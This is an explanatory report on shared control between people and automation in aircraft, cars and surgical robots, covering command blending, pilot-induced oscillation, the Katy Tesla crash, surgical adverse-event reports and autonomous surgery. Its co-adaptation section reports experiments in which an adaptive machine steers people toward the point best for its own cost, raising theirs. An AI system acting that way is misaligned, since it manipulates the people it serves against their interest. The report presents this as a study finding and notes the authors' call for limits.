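With switching, only one command takes effect at a time. When a pilot presses a button to disconnect the autopilot, only the pilot's stick moves the aircraft from then on. An override is a kind of switching that needs no separate step. The operator's command replaces the automation's while they use the control, as when a driver presses the accelerator with cruise control on.

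Weighted blending mixes the two commands:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_automation

Here u is the command that reaches the machine and a is a weight between 0 and 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that switching is the special case in which a is always 0 or 1. The weight can also change from moment to moment. Many designs estimate what the person is aiming for and give the automation more weight as the estimate becomes more certain. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), choosing the weight is difficult because too little automation leaves the operator with a high workload and too much erodes their sense of control.

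Force feedback combines the commands in the control itself. (In surgery the term usually means letting the surgeon feel the tissue.) Suppose a motor pulls the steering wheel towards the automation's chosen angle like a spring of stiffness k_a, while the driver's arms pull it towards the driver's angle like a spring of stiffness k_h. The wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

angle = (k_h·angle_human + k_a·angle_automation) / (k_h + k_a)

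This is the blending formula with a = k_h/(k_h + k_a). In ordinary blending the software sets a, but here the driver can raise it by tensing their arms. The driver also feels through the wheel which way the automation is steering, so they can notice a disagreement at once.

The Airbus A320 has a simple form of blending between its two pilots. Its computers add the movements of the two sidesticks, so if one pilot pushes fully forward while the other pulls fully back, the commands cancel. A recorded voice announces "dual input", and either pilot can hold down a button to take sole control.

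### When two safe commands average to an unsafe one

A car 2 m wide is heading straight for an obstacle that is also 2 m wide. To miss it, the car has to move more than 2 m to one side. The driver's command would take it 3 m to the left and the automation's would take it 3 m to the right. Either would avoid the obstacle. Counting left as positive, the blend moves the car

3a − 3(1 − a) = 6a − 3 metres.

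With equal weights the result is zero, and the car hits the obstacle in the middle. The same happens for any a between 1/6 and 5/6, so adjusting the weights helps only if one side gets more than 83%, which is close to switching control to that side. With force feedback, the driver would have to hold the wheel more than five times as stiffly as the motor does to steer around the obstacle.

Blending two safe commands is always safe only if every command between them is safe too. When braking for a stopped vehicle, if the driver and the automation both brake hard enough to stop in time, so does any blend. But when steering round an obstacle, the unsafe commands lie between the safe ones, so a blend of them can be unsafe. Blending can also weaken a safe command. In the earlier braking example, the car needed 75 m to stop at 6 m/s². If the automation commands 6 m/s² and the driver does nothing,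 an equal blend brakes at 3 m/s² and the car needs 150 m.

Engineers still use linear blending widely. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which develops an alternative for navigation, describes it as a common starting point. The roboticist Pete Trautman analysed its limits in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015). In one of his examples, the operator steers towards an unsafe path among obstacles. The automation's best path is far from the operator's, but a second path, which is safe and only somewhat worse, is close to the operator's. A linear blend uses only the automation's best path, so the operator and the automation seem to disagree more than they need to. Trautman's method keeps all the good paths, each with a probability, and looks for one that suits both sides. In this example, it would probably pick the second path.

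Linear blending is a special case of this method, and Trautman grants that it is optimal when the operator's path and the automation's are already close together. It therefore works best when the operator needs the least help. Trautman's method has a drawback too, because its safety guarantee depends on a probabilistic model of where the operator wants to go.

Some commands can't be averaged. If a wheelchair user commands "up" and the automation commands "right", there may be no command in between. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* solves this by blending probabilities, so the chair sometimes goes up and sometimes goes right. A car that steered left or right at random would also miss the obstacle, as long as it kept to the first direction it took.

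### The operator as a feedback controller

Even when the person and the automation are steering toward the same path, together they can make the machine oscillate. To see why, we need a model of how a person corrects an error. The best-known one comes from Duane McRuer, an American control engineer who measured pilots' responses in the 1950s and 1960s. He and Henry Jex summarised it in *A Review of Quasi-Linear Pilot Models* (1967).

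McRuer's subjects watched an error on a display and moved a stick to remove it. He found that people change how they use the stick to suit the machine. If the stick sets the machine's speed, they move it in proportion to the error. If it sets the acceleration, they also respond to how fast the error is changing, which takes them slightly longer. In both cases, the person and the machine together behave in much the same way:

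rate of correction = ω_c × (the error τ seconds ago)

This is the crossover model. The delay τ includes the time the person takes to see, decide and move, plus any lag in the machine. The crossover frequency ω_c measures how vigorously the person corrects. At 3 radians per second, someone who sees an error of 1 m starts reducing it at 3 m/s.

A late correction can push the wrong way. If the error swings back and forth, a correction that arrives half a cycle (180°) late adds to the error instead of reducing it. The correction is already a quarter of a cycle (90°) late without any delay, because a person who sets the rate of correction needs time to build up a change in position. The delay uses up part of the other 90°, and what is left is the phase margin:

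phase margin = 90° − ω_c·τ (converted to degrees).

At 3 rad/s and 0.3 s, the product is 0.9 radians, or about 52°, which leaves a margin of 38°. If a slow video link or heavy software filtering adds 0.2 s, the margin falls to 4°, and another 0.024 s would remove it. The last column of the table, calculated by solving the model's equation, gives the size of each full swing as a share of the one before.

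| Crossover frequency | Total delay | Phase margin | Each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rad/s | 0.3 s | 38° | 14% |
| 3 rad/s | 0.5 s | 4° | 88% |
| 1.8 rad/s | 0.5 s | 38° | 14% |

In the third row, the operator compensates by correcting 40% less vigorously, which restores the original margin but removes errors more slowly. Pilots learn to do this, and the usual advice in a bad oscillation is to relax pressure on the stick or let go of it. This is hard to do a few metres above a runway, where a slow correction is dangerous too.

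The model describes only a person reacting to an error they can see, and someone who can anticipate where the target will go does better than it predicts. But it gives engineers a measured regularity in human behaviour from which they can derive a stability margin, and such regularities are rare in this field. It also shows that this regularity is a property of the person and the machine together.

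### The Gripen over Stockholm

Engineers call this kind of instability pilot-induced oscillation. On 8 August 1993 a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter whose computers translate stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, was flying a display over the Stockholm Water Festival. As the pilot levelled out of a turn, he moved the stick far and fast. The aircraft responded more than he expected, he corrected, and within seconds it was out of control. He ejected, and the aircraft fell on the island of Långholmen, close to large crowds, but nobody died.

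The control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. This limit creates a delay that grows with the size of the command. A hypothetical surface that moves at 50° per second takes 0.04 s to move 2° but 0.4 s to move 20°. If the pilot reverses the stick before the surface has caught up, the surface keeps moving in its original direction. The Gripen's pilot therefore had the least phase margin when he was working hardest, and a test with gentle stick movements would not have revealed the problem.

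Sweden's accident investigators found that the manufacturer and its military customer had known that large, rapid stick movements could cause a growing oscillation. They had thought this too unlikely to matter and had not told the pilots. In effect, the aircraft's safety depended on pilots not moving the stick in a way they had never been warned about. Saab later changed the software so that a control surface reverses as soon as the stick does, even if it has not yet reached the position commanded earlier.

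The US National Research Council covered the accident in *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), written by a committee that McRuer chaired. The committee preferred the term "aircraft-pilot coupling" because "pilot-induced" suggests that the pilot is at fault.

### Drivers who adapt to a safety device

McRuer's subjects adapted to a machine within minutes. People also adapt over months, in ways that can offset a safety benefit. The best-known field study, reported by Manfred Aschenbrenner and Bernhard Biehl in *Improved Safety through Technical Measures?* (1994), compared a Munich company's taxis that had anti-lock brakes with otherwise similar ones that did not. Anti-lock brakes let a driver steer while braking hard, so they should have prevented some accidents. Among 747 accidents, the cars with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher rate, though the difference was not statistically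 significant.

The researchers also fitted hidden sensors to 20 taxis and sent observers to ride as passengers. The observers did not know which brakes the car had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes braked hard more often, took corners more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately. They seem to have used much of the extra safety to drive faster or less carefully.

These were professional drivers in one city, and later evidence from ordinary drivers is less bleak. Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang of NHTSA found in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009) that anti-lock brakes reduced overall crashes by about 6% for cars but had close to no net effect on fatal ones. An engineer would have expected a larger benefit from braking tests on a track.

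### When the machine adapts too

An anti-lock brake works the same way however people drive. But when automation learns from the operator while the operator is learning to use it, each is adapting to something that keeps changing. Researchers describe this as a game in which the person and the machine each choose actions to further their own objective, and how well each does depends on both of their actions.

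Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied a game simple enough to solve on paper. They recruited three groups of 20 people online and asked them to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible by moving a mouse or finger sideways. The person's action h was the cursor's position. The machine chose a number m that the person could not see. The bar showed the person's cost, and the machine had a different one:

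person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action m in small steps that lowered its own cost. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven adjustment rates. At the slowest rate, m stayed at −0.2, and the person's best reply was h = −0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither side gains by changing only its own action. At the fastest rate, the machine matched the person immediately, so m = h and the person's cost became 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is smallest at h = 0.2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side leads and takes account of how the other will follow. As the adjustment rate increased, people's median actions moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium, although their instructions and display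 did not change.

In the second experiment, the machine slightly shifted its response between paired 20-second trials to estimate how the person would react, then chose its best reply to the estimate. In the third, it tried two slopes L in the rule m = L·h and moved towards the one that gave it the lower cost. After ten such pairs, it had brought people close to h = 0, the point where its own cost was lowest. At a slope of 5/11, the two terms that would draw the person away from zero cancel, so zero is also the person's best choice.

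The costs below follow from the two formulas.

| Predicted outcome | h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine stays still (Nash) | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine matches the person immediately (Stackelberg) | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other's response | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine adjusts its slope to suit itself | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

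In the third experiment, people started near the second row and ended near the fourth, so their cost rose by about a fifth even though they kept choosing well. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that algorithms may need limits when their goals differ from people's. The same method could help people, for example by encouraging a patient to use a weak muscle.

The statistics in Chasnov and colleagues' 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* are less conclusive than its title suggests. In several places, the evidence for convergence is that 20 people's results did not differ significantly from the prediction, which is weaker than showing that they matched it. In the second experiment, the responses moved significantly towards the prediction but the actions did not, and in the third, the machine's final slopes differed from the predicted ones. The task was also one-dimensional, lasted under 15 minutes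 and put nobody in danger.

It is also unclear how far people follow such equilibria outside the laboratory. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, argues that people tend not to reach Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. In her model, an automated car chooses a path and a nearby human driver then responds. If the car edges into the next lane, for instance, an attentive driver there may slow down to make room. Her user study in a driving simulation suggests that a car can influence people in this way.

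### What the experiments identify

A more realistic experiment replaced the mouse with muscle signals. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues had 14 people follow a target on a screen by tensing their forearms. Electrodes picked up the muscle activity, and an algorithm called a decoder turned it into cursor movement, adapting as people practised. The game-theoretic framework predicted where each pair of user and decoder would end up. Amy Orsborn, one of the two senior researchers, told Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, that engineers had previously designed such interfaces ad hoc.

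In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) accepts the results but disputes what they reveal about the user. The researchers estimated each person's strategy by fitting a straight-line relation between what was on the screen and muscle activity over a short period. But when the decoder changes, the user also meets different situations. So the fitted line could change when the user's strategy has not, or stay the same when it has.

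Waggoner's formal proof is narrower than this objection. It constructs a user whose strategy changes only in ways that cancel out within each period or that the task never calls for, and such changes may matter little in practice. The wider objection is still reasonable for people whose responses aren't linear, and Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to separate the two effects. Until someone does, the experiment supports predictions only about this kind of user with this kind of decoder. A manufacturer that updates its decoder would need to measure the user and decoder together again.

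Software that learns how to share control has the same problem. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) points out that recordings of people working alone are poor training data, because people change their behaviour once the robot starts to help. Similarly, recordings of people driving without lane centring can't show how they will steer when it is on.

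### The crash in Katy

Override can allow a fatal crash, even though it seems to avoid these problems because the machine does what the person commands. This happened in Katy, Texas, at about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 drove along a residential street with a 30 mph limit, went straight on where the street ends at a junction, and hit a house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside.

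The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, found from the car's data that he had engaged FSD, Tesla's supervised partial automation, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. Tesla had already said that the speed was 73 mph and that the pedal was still pressed after the impact, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

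Nobody has established why he pressed the pedal. The police report noted that he was not drunk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The pedal reading could be the same whether a driver lost consciousness, mistook the accelerator for the brake or sped up deliberately. The preliminary report doesn't state whether the software kept steering after the override, or what the driver believed it was doing.

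The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said the NTSB had found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash, but the board had not yet determined a probable cause. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy, and NHTSA opened its own investigation.

### Should the person always win?

The 737 MAX is a good argument for letting the operator override the automation. MCAS acted on a false sensor reading, and the crew that landed safely did so by switching off the electric trim. Designers can't foresee every way automation will go wrong, and an operator who can always override it has some protection against the failures they missed. An override that always works is also easy to understand, which matters because operators often misjudge what the automation will do. The driver of a partially automated car is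 legally responsible for it, which would be hard to justify if the car could disregard the driver's commands.

One argument against letting the operator always override the automation is that a command doesn't always express what the operator wants. In 1972, while the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were busy with a faulty indicator light, someone apparently nudged the control column and switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed, and the airliner descended into the Everglades, killing about 100 people. An unconditional override also lets the operator steer the machine into unsafe states, so safety can be guaranteed only by assuming that they never will.

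Airbus and Boeing have settled on different compromises. In normal law, the standard flight-control mode, an Airbus blocks pilot inputs that would stall the wing. On Boeing's 777, the control column becomes harder to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can override the resistance. The extra force prevents accidental overrides, though it doesn't stop a pilot who misjudges the situation and pulls hard.

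The same difficulty is worse with an accelerator. Software that judges a driver's intention by how hard they press will treat a fully pressed pedal as the clearest command, but a slumped leg or a foot on the wrong pedal can also press it fully. Other evidence, such as the speed limit and the end of the road ahead, could help the software judge whether the driver means to accelerate. A car that accelerates from 30 to 70 mph at 4 m/s² takes about 4.5 seconds and covers 100 m, which would give the software some time to cut the power. But it could also cut the power when the driver needs to get out of the way of a truck.

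It seems sensible, then, to let the operator switch off the automation at any time but not to let every command through unchecked. Safety filters apply this idea generally by replacing a command only when it would lead to an unsafe state. Regulators have begun with a much narrower case. UN Regulation 175, in force since 2025, sets requirements for systems that limit acceleration when a driver floors the accelerator of a stationary car with an obstacle just ahead. It would not have applied in Katy, where the car was already moving.

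## Operating through a surgical robot

A driver with lane centring still sees the road directly and feels the car turn, but a surgeon using a teleoperated robot sees inside the patient only through a camera and moves the instruments only through software. On the da Vinci, the dominant robot in chest surgery, the surgeon controls every movement, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*. A guarantee for such a robot therefore depends on the surgeon knowing where the instruments are and what they are touching, not on the surgeon taking over from automation.

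### From the hand to the instrument

Sensors in the console measure how the surgeon's hands move. Software scales the movement down, filters out tremor and calculates how far each joint of the robot must turn. Motors then turn the joints. Each of these steps can mislead the surgeon.

Surgical robots can scale down the surgeon's hand movements. At a setting of 3:1, a 30 mm hand movement moves the instrument tip 10 mm, which makes fine work easier. At 2:1, the same movement moves the tip 15 mm. The setting is therefore a mode, and a surgeon who forgets that it was changed from 3:1 to 2:1 will move the tip 50% farther than intended.

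With 3:1 motion scaling, moving an instrument 100 mm takes 300 mm of hand movement, which may be more than the console allows. The surgeon then uses clutching, which means pressing a pedal to disconnect the hand controls, bringing their hands back to a comfortable position and reconnecting. After that, the position of the hands no longer shows where the instruments are. If the surgeon wrongly thinks the controls are disconnected, the instruments follow the hands back.

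A surgeon's hands tremble at roughly 10 cycles a second, faster than most deliberate movements, so software can remove much of the tremor by smoothing the signal, but smoothing also delays the signal. A simple filter with a cutoff of 5 cycles a second reduces a 10-cycle tremor to 45% of its size and delays slow movements by about 0.03 s. Lowering the cutoff to 2 cycles a second reduces the tremor to 20% but increases the delay to 0.08 s.

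The filter's delay adds to the time commands take to reach the robot and images take to come back. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with an average delay of 155 milliseconds, as Jacques Marescaux and colleagues reported in *Transatlantic Robot-Assisted Telesurgery*. An instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels about 3 mm in that time, and farther while the surgeon reacts. Delay also makes oscillation more likely, as in the crossover model.

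The motors and cables may also fail to do what the software commands. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) describes a report from a coronary bypass operation. When the surgeon moved the hand control, the forceps felt stuck, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. The surgical team cut out the damaged section and used the healthy part for the bypass.

Newer robots can have more basic problems with this path. A team at UC San Diego recently removed gallbladders from live animals with humanoid robots that surgeons controlled from a console, using a foot pedal as the clutch, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* reports that the team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery, which made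 the operations take much longer than they do with existing surgical robots.

### What comes back to the surgeon

The camera gives the surgeon a magnified, three-dimensional image of only a small area. Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that surgeons can easily lose track of where they are in the body and which way is up. At the console they also can't see the robot's arms moving in and around the patient. An instrument's shaft can press on an organ outside the image even when its tip is correctly placed in the middle of the image.

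Most surgical robots return little or no sense of touch, so the surgeon has to judge force by how far the tissue stretches or dents. *Robotic-Assisted Surgery for Primary Hepatobiliary Tumors*, a review of liver and bile duct surgery, calls this "visual haptics" and does not treat the missing touch as a major disadvantage. Alemzadeh and colleagues, however, describe vessels torn because the surgeon could not feel the tissue, and warn that grasping forceps can apply far more force than is safe.

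Both can be right, because how well a surgeon can judge force by eye depends on the tissue or material. An experienced surgeon can learn to judge force by watching soft tissue deform, but a taut thread or a stiff vessel may break with little visible warning, and no one can judge the force on tissue outside the camera's view. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci 5, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2024, offers instruments that return some of the force to the surgeon's hands.

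### How much the robot does by itself

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) sorted every surgical robot they could find in FDA records from 2015 to 2023 into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
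| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient, then carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a procedure with little human intervention | 0 | |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 | |

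The count leaves out robots cleared after December 2023, though newer reviews still rely on it. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in the records, including all three at Level 3. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 through its 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Other researchers number the levels differently. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the robot removes the bone itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. A manufacturer's claim about its robot's level therefore means little unless the manufacturer says which scale it is using.

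A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) instead describes a system by who performs each of four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. With TSolution One, the software generates a plan, the surgeon approves it, the robot mills the bone, and the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. This description is more useful for a safety guarantee than a level number because it identifies what the surgeon has to do. Lee and colleagues note that current Level 2 and 3 robots limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide on the automated actions, but they think this may not be enough at higher levels.

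### Boundaries in bone

Some robots for knee and hip surgery let the surgeon hold the cutting tool but stop it from leaving a planned region. To do this, the robot needs a plan, a way to locate the bone and a way to restrain the tool.

The surgeon marks the bone to remove on a scan, usually a CT. In the operating room, the team pins a tracker to the bone, and the surgeon touches a series of points on the bone's surface with a tracked probe. Software finds the shift and rotation that best fit these points to the scan, a step called registration. From then on, a camera follows the trackers on the bone and the tool, so the software can calculate where the tool is in the plan even if the leg moves.

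One way to hold the tool back is a robotic arm that pushes like a spring:

force = k × (distance beyond the boundary)

Inside the region the force is zero and the surgeon moves freely. The arm's stiffness k is limited, so a surgeon can still push the tool slightly past the boundary. If k is 20 N/mm, an invented but plausible value, a push of 40 N moves the tool 2 mm too far. Designers can allow for this by placing the boundary further in or by switching off the cutter at the edge. Other systems use a handheld tool whose cutter slows or retracts.

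An engineer can prove a great deal about such a boundary because it doesn't depend on what the surgeon intends. But the proof covers the tool's position relative to the scan, so it applies to the patient only if registration is correct. A 1° rotation error moves the boundary about 1 mm at a distance of 60 mm. If someone knocks the bone tracker after registration and shifts it by 3 mm, the boundary shifts with it, and the robot will allow a cut in the wrong place while its display shows the tool inside the region. The surgeon can catch this by touching a known point on the bone and checking that the display shows the tool there. The engineer therefore no longer has to assume that the surgeon will cut accurately, but must assume that the surgeon will register accurately and check again if the tracker moves.

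### Why a fixed plan fails in soft tissue

Bone keeps its shape, so six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, are enough to locate every point of it. More are needed for soft tissue because it deforms. The liver, for example, moves by a centimetre or more with breathing, bends when an instrument lifts it, and changes shape again when the surgeon cuts it. A boundary drawn on the previous day's scan could therefore be a centimetre away from the vessel it was meant to protect.

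To keep a boundary in the right place, the robot would have to measure the tissue's shape continuously, including parts hidden behind other tissue, blood or smoke. This is easier where the anatomy is confined or the target is visible. AquaBeam combines a camera view with ultrasound of the prostate to make its treatment map, and ARTAS iX, a hair transplant robot, tracks individual follicles and adjusts for the patient's movement. Most abdominal surgery has neither advantage, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot above Level 2 in general surgery.

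### What adverse-event reports contain

The largest collection of evidence on surgical robots going wrong is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause one if they recurred. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

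Alemzadeh, Leveson and colleagues found 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from January 2000 to December 2013. They classified the reports with software that parsed the written descriptions, then checked the results by hand. Of these reports, 144 were of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of device malfunctions. The rest were of another type or had no type listed.

| Problem | Reports | Share of all reports |
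|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% |
| Electrical arcing or damaged insulating covers | 1,111 | 10.5% |
| Instruments moved or switched on or off unexpectedly, or failed to respond | 1,078 | 10.1% |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% |
| Lost or blurred images | 275 | 2.6% |

The categories overlap, and many other reports concerned different faults. The system errors are the most relevant to a safety guarantee, because in many of them the robot detected a fault and stopped. For example, each joint has two position sensors, and the robot stops if they disagree by more than a set amount. Stopping would usually be safe in a factory, but during surgery it is safe only if someone at the bedside can finish the operation without the robot. The team did this in 330 of the 536 system-error reports, either through small incisions or by opening the patient up.

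Among 410 injury reports filed before 2013, Alemzadeh and colleagues attributed 62% to device malfunctions and 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. These figures do not establish how often surgeons misjudge the robot, because manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of all the reports and many descriptions gave no cause. Surgeons also could not report mistakes they never noticed, such as failing to realise that the scaling had changed.

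### Why the reports give no rate

The 10,624 reports from about 1.75 million operations give a reporting rate of 0.6%, which is not the probability that something will go wrong. The FDA warns against using the number of reports to track changes in risk, because people fail to report some events and report others more readily after publicity. Total reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while deaths and injuries stayed near 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. The rise in total reports does not necessarily mean the robots became less reliable, because the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instruments in 2012, and news coverage and FDA concerns followed in early 2013.

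The number of operations is also uncertain. Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated it for the years before 2010 by measuring graphs in the manufacturer's investor presentations. They used the larger figure where sources disagreed, and they treat their results as lower bounds on how often adverse events happen. A lower bound is a reasonable reading for events during robotic surgery, but not for harm the robot caused, because some of the reported patients would have died or been injured anyway.

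Comparisons between types of surgery have the same weakness. The researchers estimated 52.2 deaths per 100,000 robotic operations in heart, chest, and head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Heart surgery is dangerous with or without a robot, and the comparison also assumes that hospitals and manufacturers under-report equally in every specialty.

Newer studies mostly cover one kind of operation. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, found 140 reports about robotic joint replacement between July 2012 and December 2025. ROSA Recon had 46, MAKO 45 and NAVIO/Cori 33. These counts don't show which robot is safest, because they don't account for how many operations each performed. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* began with 8,364 US reports from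 2017 to 2021 on the device class that includes orthopaedic robots. Only 587 mentioned total hip replacement, and the researchers then removed duplicates and unrelated cases from those. For robotic surgery as a whole, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still calls the analysis by Alemzadeh and colleagues the most comprehensive.

### AI-assisted navigation in sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head, but doesn't move the instruments. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software, which identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

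In the system's first three years or so on the market, before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters has counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). These reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

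Two patients have sued in Texas over strokes they had after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims or review the records, which are under a court order. If the lawyer's account is right, the surgeon could have followed the display correctly and still injured the patient.

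Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during operations in which something went wrong. It sees no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

Integra is right that the reports can't establish the cause. The rise from eight reports to at least 100 is large enough to justify an investigation, but nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, and lawsuits can prompt more reports. To find out whether the new software was the cause, investigators would need recordings of the position it displayed and an independent measurement of where the instrument was. They could also run the old and new software on the same recorded operations and compare their errors.

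Reuters reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found 182 recalls involving 60 FDA-authorised devices that use AI. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

### A robot that clips and cuts by itself

In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University had a robot perform part of a gallbladder removal without human help. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested it on eight pig gallbladders that were outside the animals' bodies and had not been used in its training. The robot had to grasp the gallbladder, identify the duct and artery that connect it to the body, place clips on them and cut between the clips. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that this sequence involves 17 tasks. The robot completed all of them on all eight organs, though more slowly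 than a human surgeon.

The robot learned by imitation from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 other pig gallbladders, according to the project page for *SRT-H*. In some demonstrations, the people collecting the data deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

The software has two parts. One uses the camera images to write an instruction in ordinary language, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The other turns the instruction and the images into movements. Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and correct it by speaking.

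The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier moves toward both tubes instead of one, and the software redirects it. These corrections matter because errors accumulate over a long procedure. A robot that succeeded at each task 99% of the time but could not recover from errors would complete all 17 tasks only 84% of the time.

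Eight successes are too few to show that the robot is reliable. A robot that failed in 30% of operations would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row. The organs also had no circulation and didn't move with breathing. The robot coped when the team used red dye to imitate blood, an appearance it had not trained on, but the dye didn't keep flowing as blood does from a cut artery. The experiment also left out most of the operation, including detaching the gallbladder from the liver. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* warns that robots trained by imitation remain brittle in situations unlike their training data. Inflamed or unusual anatomy could be such a situation.

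An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), has operated on a live pig. According to ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*, the university reported in January 2022 that STAR had performed the surgery laparoscopically under human supervision.

### Will the surgeon notice in time?

Axel Krieger, one of the senior researchers on SRT-H, told Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand. None of the eight trials required this, so they don't show how well it would work. Researchers have timed drivers' takeovers in many experiments, but there appears to be no comparable research on how quickly surgeons notice and correct an autonomous robot's error.

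A surgeon may have very little time to stop a robot's mistake. Suppose the robot places a clip on the wrong duct and the jaws close within one second. A surgeon who took 2.72 seconds to respond, the average for drivers in those experiments, would be too late. The surgeon would also have to recognize that it was the wrong duct, which may be harder than seeing a stopped car. A robot that paused before each irreversible step would give the surgeon more time, but after hundreds of correct clips the surgeon might approve the next one without looking closely.

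Software might notice some errors sooner. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) describes a monitor that identifies which gesture the surgeon is making and checks for errors typical of that gesture. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, the monitor scored 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing. Both were practice tasks, and the study did not test whether surgeons could respond to the alarms.

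Researchers could fairly easily design an experiment to test how well surgeons catch a robot's errors. They could have surgeons supervise a robot on animal organs or in a simulator, insert an error after a long run of correct actions, and measure how long the surgeon takes to stop the robot and how far the instrument has moved by then.

### What regulators ask about use errors

Medical-device regulators already require tests of how people use a device. The main international standard, IEC 62366-1, defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result different from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, and it doesn't imply that the user is at fault. If surgeons press the wrong pedal because two pedals feel alike, that is a use error, and the manufacturer has to consider changing the pedals.

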